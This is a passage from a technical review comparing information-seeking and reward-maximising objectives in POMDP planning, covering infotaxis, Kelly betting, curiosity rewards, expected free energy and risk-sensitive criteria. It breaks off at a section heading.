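Entropy is still a fair guide, but the two groups disagree about why. Vergassola and colleagues argued that the expected search time is at least e^(S − 1), where S is the entropy in natural logarithms, so a fast search has to lower the entropy. Loisy and Eloy reply that this bound holds only if the searcher picks up no more clues on the way. They also tried minimising the expected value of 2^(H − 1), the corresponding quantity in bits, but this worked less well than minimising H. They instead attribute entropy's usefulness to the shape of v*, which is lowest where the belief is certain and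 bulges upward in between. This is the forager's V-shaped value graph turned upside down, because the searcher is trying to minimise time. Entropy has the same general shape, so actions that lower one tend to lower the other.

### How well infotaxis searches

Loisy and Eloy tested infotaxis on grids of one, two and three dimensions, with a few runs in four. They left out wind. Searches without wind are harder because a detection gives some information about the source's distance but none about its direction. They varied the strength of the source and how far its smell carried. Every search started with a detection at the centre of a grid large enough for its edges to have almost no effect.

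The chance of never finding the source was below 0.1% in nearly every setting. The researchers also tried four simpler policies, such as heading for the likeliest cell or moving to wherever the source was most likely to be on the next step. These typically failed in more than 1% of searches, and some in more than 10%. With no information about direction, the belief is nearly symmetrical around the searcher, so a searcher that acts as though its best guess were right can get stuck in a loop. Vergassola and colleagues had called chasing the best guess "very risky" for a similar reason.

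The mean search time matched what the researchers expected of a good policy. With a strong source, it approached the time needed to walk straight to it. With a very weak source, it approached the time needed to sweep the whole area, and exceeded that only in some small one-dimensional searches.

The standard deviation of infotaxis's search time was between 0.6 and 1.1 times the mean in one dimension, 0.7 to 1.9 times in two, 1.0 to 2.7 times in three, and about 3 times in four. Those are large fluctuations for a policy valued mainly for its safety, but by "safe" Loisy and Eloy mean that extremely long searches are rare. The 2007 paper had reported an exponential tail, in which the share of searches still running falls by the same factor in every equal interval. Loisy and Eloy sampled the rare long searches more thoroughly and found a heavier tail, though it still falls faster than any power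 law. Vergassola and colleagues note that a searcher walking at random would have a power-law tail, with the probability of a search time T falling only as 1/T².

The low failure rate partly depends on the grid. In *On the trajectories and performance of Infotaxis, an information-based greedy search algorithm*, Barbieri, Cocco and Monasson (2010) let the searcher move through continuous space. It found nearby sources almost every time in two dimensions but only about 80% of the time in three, and it tended to linger wherever it had just detected something. On a grid, every visit rules out a whole cell, so the searcher moves on, but in continuous space its path rules out almost nothing. The researchers attribute the lingering to maximising immediate information greedily and suggest planning over a longer horizon.

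### Nothing left to learn

Most of the exceptions to the low failure rate in Loisy and Eloy's tests came from searches that should have been easy. If the source is strong and close, the searcher may locate it exactly before reaching it. The entropy is then zero and no move can lower it, so the searcher, which Loisy and Eloy describe as "lost", has no reason to walk the last few steps.

They consider this a marginal problem and suggest an easy fix, sending the searcher to the source as soon as it knows the location. This works for a search, but it is a rule about reward, which the designer has to add because the information objective doesn't contain it. Infotaxis mostly doesn't need the rule because reaching the source also removes any remaining uncertainty about its location. Tasks in which collecting the reward doesn't resolve the uncertainty need such a rule throughout. In the Tiger problem,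 opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door and returns the entropy to 1 bit, so a pure information-seeker would listen forever and lose 1 unit of reward per step.

### Planning further ahead and counting distance

Infotaxis considers only the next step, so its searches might be slower because it doesn't plan further ahead, not because it has the wrong objective. Loisy and Eloy separated these explanations with N-step infotaxis, which examines every sequence of N moves and maximises the total information gain. The computation required grows exponentially with N. In one dimension, N-step infotaxis shortened the mean search by 40% in the smallest domain and by 15% and 7% in larger ones. The reductions were 3% and 11% in two dimensions, and levelled off at 3% in three. In one two-dimensional case, planning five steps ahead gave slower searches than planning one step ahead, which should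 not happen if information is the right objective.

Changing the objective worked better. Space-aware infotaxis, which Loisy and Eloy introduced in the same paper, looks one step ahead and minimises the expected value of

J = log₂(D + 2^(H − 1) − ½)

where D is the average distance to the source according to the belief. The expression is an estimate of the time remaining. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely cells, and checking that many one by one takes (2^H − 1) ÷ 2 steps on average, or 2^(H − 1) − ½. Adding D allows for the walk. The logarithm gives J the same upward bulge as v*. The formula has no setting to tune, and a searcher that knows where the source is will go there, because D falls with every step.

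The researchers also trained neural networks by deep reinforcement learning to approximate v* itself. They kept enlarging the networks until the policies stopped improving, which suggests the results are close to optimal. Training took a lot of computation, so they did it only in one and two dimensions.

| | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation ÷ mean, infotaxis | 0.6–1.1 | 0.7–1.9 | 1.0–2.7 |
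| Standard deviation ÷ mean, space-aware | 0.6–1.3 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.0–2.3 |
| Time saved over infotaxis, space-aware | 10–50% | 5–15% | 2–3% |
| Time saved over infotaxis, deep learning | 20–50% | 5–16% | not trained |

Infotaxis therefore loses a lot of time in one dimension but rather little in two. Loisy and Eloy expect this loss to keep shrinking as dimensions are added. There are more places to rule out, so removing uncertainty takes up more of the search and is more often the best choice.

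One explanation for why infotaxis is reliable but slow is that it is "inherently risk-averse". The table only partly supports the idea that it trades speed for consistency. Space-aware infotaxis was faster, with a similar spread relative to the mean. The trained policies were also faster, and they failed less than once in a million searches. Infotaxis is clearly safer than simply heading for the most likely cell, but these results do not show that it is safer than a good reward-maximiser. In two and three dimensions, however, a searcher using space-aware infotaxis can return to its starting area and stay trapped there if the source is so weak that it detects almost nothing.

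### Too safe in a wind

In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) compared the policies in wind. They computed a quasi-optimal policy on a grid of 81 by 41 cells with a solver called Perseus, then ran each policy 20,000 times from a starting point 49 steps from the source. With a source of medium strength, the quasi-optimal policy took an average of 39.1 steps more than the direct route, space-aware infotaxis 43.8 more and infotaxis 75.5 more. Including the 49 direct steps, the search was about 41% longer with infotaxis than with the quasi-optimal policy.

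The researchers conclude that infotaxis tends to be too safe, since it seldom takes extremely long but also seldom arrives quickly. They recorded no failures for infotaxis and one for the quasi-optimal policy. QMDP, a greedier policy that ignores the value of information, took 97.9 extra steps, with a much heavier tail.

Estimated roughly from the standard errors of these means, the standard deviation of search time was around 40 steps for both infotaxis and the quasi-optimal policy, and about 200 for QMDP. The standard deviation was about a third of the mean for infotaxis and about half for the quasi-optimal policy, but infotaxis has the lower ratio only because its mean search time is longer. In absolute terms, infotaxis was little or no more consistent than near-optimal planning here, though it was much more consistent than QMDP.

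All these searchers had a correct model of how the odour spreads, and the ranking can change when the model is wrong or the planner is poor. Loisy and Heinonen (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*, compared several solvers on four versions of the search. Deep reinforcement learning gave the fastest policies in three. In the fourth, a long search in wind with hardly any detections, its policy was slower than infotaxis, and the researchers could not establish why.

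Infotaxis also saves computation because it needs no solving beforehand. In the same study, deep reinforcement learning could take several days to produce a policy, and a solver called Sarsop took a couple of hours. The standard form of another solver, Perseus, could not find good policies, and the researchers got it to work partly by using infotaxis to collect the beliefs it planned on. A good information-seeking rule can therefore help even a designer who wants to maximise reward.

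### Kelly betting, where information is reward

In a search, information is a proxy for the time remaining. In another setting, maximising reward and maximising information coincide exactly. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of games before the bookmaker hears them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, but the wire is noisy and gives the right result with probability q.

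Suppose the gambler always stakes a fraction f of all the money in hand on the result that the wire gives. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series of bets, the capital grows at a rate of

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. This is largest when f = 2q − 1, and substituting that value gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

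The right-hand side is 1 bit minus the entropy that remains after the gambler hears the wire. This is the information gain, also called the mutual information between the message and the result. Without the wire, the best growth rate is zero, so the wire raises it by exactly this amount.

If the wire is right 75% of the time, as the forager's look is, the gambler should stake half the capital on each bet. G is then 0.189, the same number of bits as the forager gained from its first look. In the long run, the capital grows by about 14% per bet and doubles roughly every five bets.

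To maximise expected capital, the gambler would instead stake everything on every bet. After 20 bets the mean would be about 3,300 times the starting capital, but the gambler would have lost everything unless the wire had been right all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.3%. Staking half each time, as Kelly's rule prescribes here, gives a lower mean of about 87 times the starting capital and a median of about 14 times. A gambler who follows the rule can lose any single race but never goes bust, as *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out. The objective that makes information equal to reward therefore already strongly favours consistency.

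Kelly's result requires that the gambler can reinvest winnings and choose how much to stake. It also holds when the odds do not match the true probabilities, but it becomes less simple if the bookmaker keeps a cut. Kelly gave a counterexample in which the gambler's wife allows a bet of one dollar a week and no reinvestment. This gambler should maximise expected winnings.

A second wire, also right 75% of the time and with independent errors, shows how much the condition matters. It adds 0.143 bits of information for both gamblers. For the one-dollar gambler, the first wire is worth 50 cents a week and the second adds nothing, just as the forager's second look did not raise the expected reward of its choice. The reinvesting gambler benefits from the second wire by varying the stake, betting 80% when the wires agree, which happens 62.5% of the time, and nothing when they disagree. This raises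 the growth rate from 0.189 to 0.332.

The information must also concern the outcome of the bet, and the gambler must judge its reliability correctly. In *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022), the growth rate equals the mutual information minus a penalty for the gap between the true probabilities and those the gambler acts on. If the wire is right 75% of the time but the gambler thinks it is right 95% of the time, the gambler will stake 90% of the capital on each bet, and the capital will shrink by about 9% per bet. According to *KellyBench* (2026), this is why Bill Benter, who applied Kelly's rule to betting on a large scale, staked only a fraction of what it recommended.

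### Rewards that favour worse evidence

Kelly's equality holds for mutual information, but not for every quantity researchers have used to encourage curiosity. Many learning systems receive an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience rather than its success at a task. Viteri and colleagues asked whether a policy that perfectly maximises such a reward also collects the best evidence.

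The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it chooses permanently between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

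Inspection gives strictly better evidence. An agent that inspected knows the rule behind the display's random output, so it could generate that output itself and produce the kind of record that an agent that skipped inspection has. The agent that skipped inspection cannot work out what inspection would have shown, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

Several well-known intrinsic rewards lead to the wrong choice. Viteri and colleagues proved the following for policies that maximise each reward exactly:

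- A count-based reward pays more for observations the agent has seen less often. Every best policy skips inspection if the run lasts 64 steps or more, because the display keeps supplying varied observations.
- A surprise reward pays for observations that the agent's forecast made unlikely. Every best policy skips inspection at any discount factor between 0 and 1, because the display's randomness stays unpredictable for ever.
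- An empowerment reward pays for the influence that the agent's actions can have on what it observes later. The best policies again skip inspection, because only a working display responds to the buttons.

These rewards have the same fault as the observation-entropy bonus that Laouar and colleagues tested. Information gain about the state of the world passes the test, because an agent rewarded for it inspects over any finite horizon and with any discount factor below 1. The agent is indifferent only over an infinite run without discounting. With the researchers' probabilities, both policies then gain 2 bits in total, since an agent that listens forever eventually becomes nearly certain of the state.

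How an objective adds up learning also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four random binary digits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One of the rewards that Viteri and colleagues examined is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four digits at once raises one of the 16 possible combinations from a probability of 1/16 to certainty and lowers the rest to zero, for a total change of 1.875. Learning a single digit halves the possibilities, which is a total change of 1, so learning three digits one at a time earns 3. The agent therefore prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain avoids this flaw because learning all four digits earns 4 bits, while learning three earns only 3.

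They proved that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some probability, total undiscounted information gain is always higher for a policy that collects strictly better evidence. The alarm example therefore does not defeat the case for information-seeking if the agent maximises information gain about the state. This defence does not extend to rewards for novelty, surprise or control.

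## The case for putting both in the objective

An agent that maximises only information gain needs an extra rule to make it collect a reward that gives it no information. A reward-maximiser that plans only a few steps ahead may stop gathering information too early. Adding an information term to the reward can correct both problems. Space-aware infotaxis, for example, combines entropy with the distance to the source. The designer of a combined objective must decide how much reward a unit of information is worth.

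### Rewards that depend on the belief

In an ordinary POMDP the reward depends on the state and the action, so it cannot pay the agent for knowing something. Araya-López and colleagues removed this limit with the ρ-POMDP, in which the reward ρ(b, a) can be any function of the belief. A mixed objective then has the form

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + w × I(b, a)

where the sum is the ordinary expected reward, I is a measure of information and w is its weight. One of their measures is log₂|S| − H(b), where |S| is the number of states. For the forager it is 0 at 50/50, 0.189 bits at 75/25 and 1 bit when the state is certain. This measure pays for being certain at every step, whereas information gain pays only for becoming more certain.

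Most POMDP solvers need a convex value function made of straight pieces, one for each plan worth keeping. Araya-López and colleagues proved that the value function stays convex if the belief reward is convex, as this one is. The entropy curve has no straight pieces, so they replaced it with a set of tangent lines, which lets standard solvers work with small changes. The error shrinks as the tangents get closer together, and over an unlimited horizon it totals at most the one-step error divided by 1 − γ.

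Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan (2015), in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*, analysed an alternative that rewards correct predictions. At every step the agent takes an ordinary action and also guesses the state, receiving 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess does not affect the world, so the agent guesses the most likely state, and its expected prediction reward is the probability of that state.

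They proved the two designs equivalent, because each tangent line corresponds to one possible guess. Suppose the designer approximates negative entropy with tangents at 70/30 and 30/70. Each matching guess earns −0.51 bits when correct and −1.74 bits when wrong. At a 70/30 belief, the better guess has an expected reward of −0.88, which is exactly the negative entropy. At 90/10, its expected reward is −0.64, while the negative entropy is −0.47. Adding more guesses would close the gap.

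The payoffs for guessing determine which observations are worth making. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, the forager gains nothing from a second look at 75/25, because its chance of guessing correctly stays at 75% on average. In the systems Satsangi and colleagues have in mind, such as surveillance cameras, a person acts on what the system learns, and the designer can choose payoffs that suit that person's decision.

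### Insurance against a wrong starting belief

*POMDP solving* (Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel, Farges and colleagues, 2010) gives an early argument for a weighted sum. In its example, an agent is in one of two states, each with its own correct action. The correct action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns −1. The agent can first make a perfect observation, which reduces its reward by 0.5.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its state. Acting at once has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and observing first always earns 0.5, so a reward-maximiser acts at once. The mixed objective gives reward a weight of 1 − λ and subtracts λ times the entropy. Under this objective, the agent observes first if λ is above about 0.17. Observing first reduces the mean reward from 0.6 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 0.8 to zero.

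The agent gains much more from observing when it is in the state it considered unlikely, where acting at once earns −1 and observing still earns 0.5. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues recommend the mixture for such cases, but they could not find a general formula for the best λ. They also give an example in which the entropy term makes no difference because it penalises every action equally.

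### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce free energy, a measure of how badly an agent's internal model fits what it observes. When planning, the agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form, which for a single step is

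G(a) = −E[ln P̃(o)] − E[KL(b′ ‖ b)]

E is an average over the observations o that the agent expects after action a. The preference distribution P̃ gives high probability to the observations the designer wants. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far an observation moves the belief from b to b′, and its average is the information gain. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

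If the designer makes P̃(o) proportional to e raised to the reward for o, the first term equals the negative expected reward plus a constant. Minimising G then means maximising expected reward plus information gain. *Active inference* (2019) accordingly treats exploring and exploiting as two ways of reducing uncertainty.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide expected free energy differently, into risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is the distance between the states a plan leads to and the preferred states, ambiguity is the noise in the expected observations, and novelty is what the agent would learn about the parameters of its model. A good plan has low risk, low ambiguity and high novelty.

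*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) cites as an advantage that the information term follows from the formula, whereas earlier designers had added one by hand. Nuijten and colleagues derive the whole objective from the same kind of inference that active inference uses for perception. But to do so, they add priors that favour informative plans, chosen specifically to produce the information term. The derivation unifies planning and perception, but it does not show that an agent using this objective earns more reward.

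The formula also contains an implicit weight on information gain. Wei shows that multiplying the rewards in P̃ by λ is equivalent to weighting the information gain by 1/λ. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), who defend the approach, likewise say in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that the weight becomes the scale of the preference.

### A substitute for planning ahead

Critics see no need for an information bonus, because a planner that works through all its future beliefs already values information for the reward it brings. Defenders reply that such planning usually takes too much computation and that the bonus substitutes for it. Wei's analysis supports each side for a different kind of planner.

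In its original form, expected free energy scores a fixed sequence of actions. The planner predicts how the state will change, but not how later observations will change its belief. This is open-loop planning, and without a bonus it gives the agent no reason to look. Wei proved that the future value an open-loop planner misses by leaving out one observation is between zero and

R ÷ (1 − γ) × √(2I)

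where R is the largest possible reward and I is the information gain in nats. Information gain therefore limits what an observation can be worth, but an observation with a high gain may still be worth nothing.

Wei then derived upper limits on how much reward each planner loses compared with the best policy:

- without the bonus: A + KγRĪ ÷ (1 − γ)²
- with the bonus: A + KγRĪ ÷ (1 − γ)² − KĪ ÷ (1 − γ)

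Here Ī is the average information gain under the best policy, and A and K are the same for both planners. The bonus lowers the limit on the loss, but often not by much. With R = 10 and γ = 0.95, it removes about 0.5% of the middle term. Lowering the limit also does not guarantee a smaller loss. The proof assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. An observation with two possible results can yield at most 0.69 nats, so the theorem does not cover the Tiger problem or the forager.

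The forager shows that weighted information gain can be a rough substitute for the value of looking. With two steps left and a 50/50 belief, a look provides 0.131 nats and adds 5 to expected reward, before subtracting the penalty of 1 for looking. An open-loop planner would need a weight of about 7.6 on information to look at all, and about 38 to value the look correctly. With two steps left and a 75/25 belief, another look provides 0.099 nats but adds nothing to expected reward, so the correct weight is zero and no constant weight is right for both looks.

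*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a planner that takes account of its future beliefs. Wei notes that the reward part of its objective is identical to the objective of the best POMDP policy, and that the information term makes the full objective different. In one of the paper's simulations, a rat in an unfamiliar maze avoids places it has already visited, and stops doing so when the information term is removed. The term clearly causes the exploration there, but the simulation does not show that a reward-maximiser that planned further ahead would have needed it.

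### Testing a weight of one

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested whether a weight of 1, with information in nats, works across many tasks. In most of them the agent pays for as many observations as it likes and then commits, which ends the episode. All the agents knew the true model and updated their beliefs exactly. There were six:

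- a myopic agent that maximises reward one step ahead
- a planner that maximises reward over a few steps
- a one-step agent that adds w times the information gain to the reward
- a planner that adds the same bonus over a few steps
- an expected-free-energy agent, which is the planner with a bonus and w = 1
- a purely epistemic agent, which counts information and the price of observations but scores every commitment at zero.

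For each task, the researchers tested nine values of the weight w between 0.1 and 100 and chose the one with the highest success rate. The tuned agents are therefore weak baselines for comparing reward. In a separate sweep of weights from 0.01 to 200, agents earned the most reward at a weight of 0.5 or 1 in each of five tasks, but their success rate peaked at weights between 20 and 200.

### More accurate diagnoses for less reward

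In the diagnosis task, a patient has one of four conditions, and the agent can run two kinds of test. Each test indicates which of two pairs the condition belongs to, and is right 80% of the time. The two kinds of test pair the conditions differently. The reward is −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −50 for a wrong one. The planners search three steps ahead.

| Agent | Tests | Correct | Mean reward | Standard error | Standard deviation |
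|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 2.0 | 64.2% | −13.48 | 0.41 | 29.0 |
| Planner | 5.9 | 89.2% | −2.37 | 0.26 | 18.4 |
| Expected free energy (w = 1) | 9.7 | 97.1% | −1.50 | 0.15 | 10.6 |
| One-step bonus (w = 100) | 13.3 | 99.2% | −3.75 | 0.10 | 7.1 |
| Planner with bonus (w = 100) | 13.2 | 99.3% | −3.63 | 0.10 | 7.1 |

The one-step agent with a large bonus ran 7.4 more tests than the planner, which lowered its reward by 7.4. Its diagnoses were also correct 10 percentage points more often. A wrong diagnosis earns 60 less than a correct one, so the extra accuracy added 6.0. The agent therefore earned about 1.4 less than the planner.

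The ± figures that Cooper and Velasquez report are standard errors over 5,000 episodes. Multiplying them by √5,000, or about 70.7, gives the standard deviation across single episodes, shown in the last column. The success rates confirm this reading. For the planner, the difference between right and wrong diagnoses alone would produce a standard deviation of 60 × √(0.892 × 0.108) = 18.6.

The large bonus lowered the run-to-run spread by about 62%, and the share of wrong diagnoses fell from one in nine to one in 125. The robustness ratio doesn't help in judging this trade-off because the means are negative, and a smaller spread makes a negative ratio look worse.

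The agent with w = 1 earned more on average than the planner, and its results varied less. No policy can earn more on average than exact reward-maximisation, but the planner looked only three steps ahead, so it could be beaten. Three simple stopping rules closely match the results. An agent that waits for a lead of two on each kind of test runs 5.9 tests on average and is right 88.6% of the time, much like the planner. A lead of three gives 9.7 tests and 97.0%, like expected free energy, and a lead of four gives 13.2 tests and 99.2%, like the agents with large bonuses.

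Of these three rules, stopping at a lead of three has the highest mean. The planner stops at a lead of two because only three contrary results in a row would change its diagnosis, and the benefit of checking is too small in a three-step search. A planner with a long enough horizon would earn at least as much as the agent with w = 1, without a bonus. In this task the bonus made up for missing planning depth, as its defenders say. But the bonus also needed some planning depth to work, since with γ at 0.95 the agent ran only about six tests and lost most of its advantage.

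### Tiger, and a task with cheap mistakes

In Tiger, where the planners searched six steps ahead, the bonus made almost no difference. The planner without it earned an average of 5.15 and the expected free energy planner earned 5.23, both with a standard error of about 0.1. Both listened about 4.2 times and chose the right door 99.5% of the time. This matches the best rule when opening a door ends the game, which is to listen until one side leads by three observations.

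The purely epistemic agent never listened. It opened a door at random, was right 50.1% of the time and averaged −44.93. Cooper and Velasquez had removed the rewards and penalties for opening a door from its objective but kept the penalty for listening. Opening a door therefore scored 0, while a first listen scored −0.73, which is the penalty of −1 plus an expected information gain of 0.27 nats. Further listens could not make up the difference, because two equally likely states leave only 0.69 nats to learn. A pure information-seeker that ignored the listening penalty would listen forever.

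By the same arithmetic, this agent should have committed at once in Tileworld, where it searches a grid for a hidden target and each scan carries a penalty of 1 and yields at most 0.19 nats. Instead, it scanned 200 times and never found the target, and Cooper and Velasquez do not explain why.

A large bonus does the most harm when a mistake loses little reward. In a small two-state testbed, each observation is right 75% of the time and subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the final choice earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The planner made 3.2 observations, was right 90.5% of the time and averaged 0.49. With w = 50 it made 14.0 observations, was right 99.9% of the time and averaged −0.40. The 10.8 extra observations subtracted 1.08, while the extra accuracy added only 0.19 because avoiding a mistake gains just 2. In Tiger, where a mistake is 110 worse than a success, w = 100 still earned 4.13,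 compared with 5.02 for w = 1 in the same set of runs.

Even a weight of 1 was too high in the testbed, where the agent made 5.6 observations and averaged 0.39, about a fifth less than the planner. The testbed is the forager's original problem with every payoff divided by ten. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would leave the reward-maximising policy unchanged but make information count for a tenth as much relative to reward, so the agent with w = 1 would stop at a lead of two, as the planner does. Measuring information in nats therefore does not determine the right weight, because the designer can still choose the unit of reward.

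### Results on larger tasks

Cooper and Velasquez also used a bandit task, in which one of four options pays 10 and the others pay 1, and an inspection task, in which an agent moves between components and tests them for faults. The table gives mean rewards, with success rates or accuracy in brackets where reported.

| Task | Planner | w = 1 | Planner with larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 5.65 (70%) | 6.27 (87%) | 3.78 (99.8%), w = 100 |
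| Tileworld, 36 cells | −21.47 (74%) | −21.13 (73%) | −24.31 (98%), w = 100 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47, w = 5 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82, w = 5 |
| Inspection, 8 components | −17.85 (73%) | −20.60 (88%) | −22.82 (95%), w = 5 |
| Inspection, 16 components | −46.09 (78%) | −45.71 (86%) | −43.51 (91%), w = 5 |

A weight of 1 usually did well, but not always. With eight components to inspect, the planner without a bonus earned 2.75 more, a difference many times the standard error. A weight of 5 earned the most with eight rocks and with 16 components. With 16 components, it earned 2.20 more than a weight of 1, with a standard error of about 0.9 on each mean.

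The bonus helped most when a single observation had no benefit that a short search could find. On a Tileworld grid of 64 cells, the planner found the target in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 66.5% for w = 1. In a navigation task where every move gave a clue, an agent that simply headed for the most likely cell earned the most on all three grid sizes.

The effect on consistency also varied between tasks. In the bandit task, the standard deviation was roughly 4.2 for the planner, 3.5 with w = 1 and 2.8 with w = 100. In the eight-component inspection task, it was about 17 for all three agents, even though the bonuses greatly improved accuracy.

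Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 two-state problems at random and checked whether w = 1 came close to the best reward. It did in 9% of the problems with a one-step horizon, 22% with two steps and 32% with three. These results only weakly support their conclusion that designers no longer need to search for a weight.

### Setting the weight

Nuijten and de Vries offer better evidence that one setting can serve several tasks, although their agent must also learn how its world works. They used four simulated control problems with sparse rewards, such as swinging a pendulum upright. With the same preference scale throughout, the agent kept the pendulum upright for 75% of its tenth episode and a pole on a cart upright for 89%. It did better on both than another agent whose exploration bonus they had tuned for each problem. Without the information terms, it failed to reach the goal in its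 tenth episode on three of the four problems, although a random policy did reach it.

Other researchers let the weight change as the agent learns. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, studied agents that learn a fixed hidden quantity while trying to perform well. At each step they require a weight of at least

minₓ (expected regret of x ÷ information gain of x)

where x is an available action and regret is the shortfall from the best outcome. Under some further conditions, the belief then converges to the truth and total regret stays below a known limit. That limit rises with the largest weight used, as does the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) sets the weight from a similar ratio and reduces it as the belief settles.

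Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, explain why a constant weight on information gain can fail when the agent must learn how actions change the state. After N tries of an action, the error in its estimated value shrinks as 1/√N, but the information gain shrinks as 1/N. The bonus therefore fades too quickly, and an agent that has had bad luck with the best action may never try it again. They prove that the probability of this does not fall as the run gets longer, so the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

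Their remedy is to use the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards and a slowly growing factor. The bonus then shrinks at the right rate and scales with the unit of reward. With a fixed reward function, the corrected agent had no better guarantee than a standard method that explores according to its uncertainty about future reward. Its guarantee was better than that method's when an adversary kept choosing new goals in response to the data the agent had collected.

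## The case for optimising consistency directly

An information bonus made results more consistent in only some of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks, so a designer who adds one for consistency is relying on a side effect. The designer could instead include consistency in the objective and have the planner determine how much information that requires.

### Three criteria

Each of the following criteria scores the total reward X of a run.

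- Mean minus a variance penalty: E[X] − λ Var(X). The weight λ says how much mean reward the designer would give up to remove one unit of variance.
- Exponential utility: the agent maximises the average of −e^(−θX), which counts large losses far more heavily than large gains. The score is easier to read as a certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the agent considers as good as the gamble. It equals −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θX)], and a larger θ means more aversion to risk.
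- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the mean of the worst fraction α of runs. If q(u) is the reward that a fraction u of runs fall short of, CVaR equals (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

The first two are closely related, because for small risks the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. Bäuerle and Rieder (2017) note in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* that this formula is exact for normally distributed rewards.

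The Tiger problem shows how far they can differ when rewards are not normally distributed. These scores are for the version that ends when the agent first opens a door, with listening that is 85% accurate.

| Lead required before opening | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation | 18.9 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
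| Certainty equivalent, θ = 0.02 | −3.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of games | −61.3 | −11.9 | −4.9 | −5.4 |

With a lead of three, for example, the agent meets the tiger in 0.55% of games, and its average reward in those games is −104.2. The rest of the worst 5% are the slowest of the other games, which make up 4.45% of all games and average about −0.55. The average reward across the worst 5% is −11.9.

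The variance penalty leaves the best lead at three, as for a reward-maximiser. The exponential utility's best lead is four, although with θ/2 at 0.01 it should rank the leads almost as the variance penalty does. The approximation fails because the rare loss of 100 is so far from the mean that the exponential weights it much more than the variance does. CVaR also favours a lead of four. At a lead of five, the agent opens the tiger's door in almost none of the worst 5% of games, and in most of them it listens 13 times or more.

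Unlike the other two criteria, a variance penalty can also make an agent reject a gamble that never pays less than the sure option, because unusually high rewards add to the variance. For example, an agent with λ = 0.05 would choose a sure reward of 0 over an even chance of 0 or 100, because it scores the gamble at 50 − 0.05 × 2,500 = −75.

### Remembering the reward so far

A reward-maximiser doesn't need to keep track of how much it has already earned, because past reward adds the same amount to the value of every option. Most risk-averse agents do need to keep track of it. Suppose an agent's utility counts each unit of total reward below zero in full and each unit above zero at half. It can take a gamble that brings 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, or it can pass. With a total of zero so far, gambling changes its utility by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 on average, so it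 should pass. With the same belief about the world but a total of 20 so far, the average change is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1, so it should gamble.

In a POMDP, the agent may not know its total reward so far, because the reward can depend on the hidden state. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the agent must then track a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the total. Separate distributions would not be enough, because a state that is bad now has often been bad all along, which lowers the total. If the agent can see its rewards, the ordinary belief over hidden states and a running total are enough. Either way, the planner has at least one more quantity to search over in a problem that is already hard.

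Exponential utility avoids most of this. Since e^(−θ(s + x)) = e^(−θs) × e^(−θx), a known past total s multiplies every option's score by the same factor and doesn't affect the choice. If past rewards are hidden, the agent needs only a reweighted belief. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the agent has lost nothing so far if it is in the first and 10 if it is in the second. With θ = 0.1, the weights are 1 and e¹ = 2.72, so the agent plans as though the second state had a probability of 0.73. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) partly attributes the exponential's prominence in the field to this convenience. Discounting complicates it a little, because the effective θ is multiplied by the discount factor at each step. The agent must therefore count steps, and it becomes less risk-averse as the run goes on.

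### Planning for the worst runs in an unknown world

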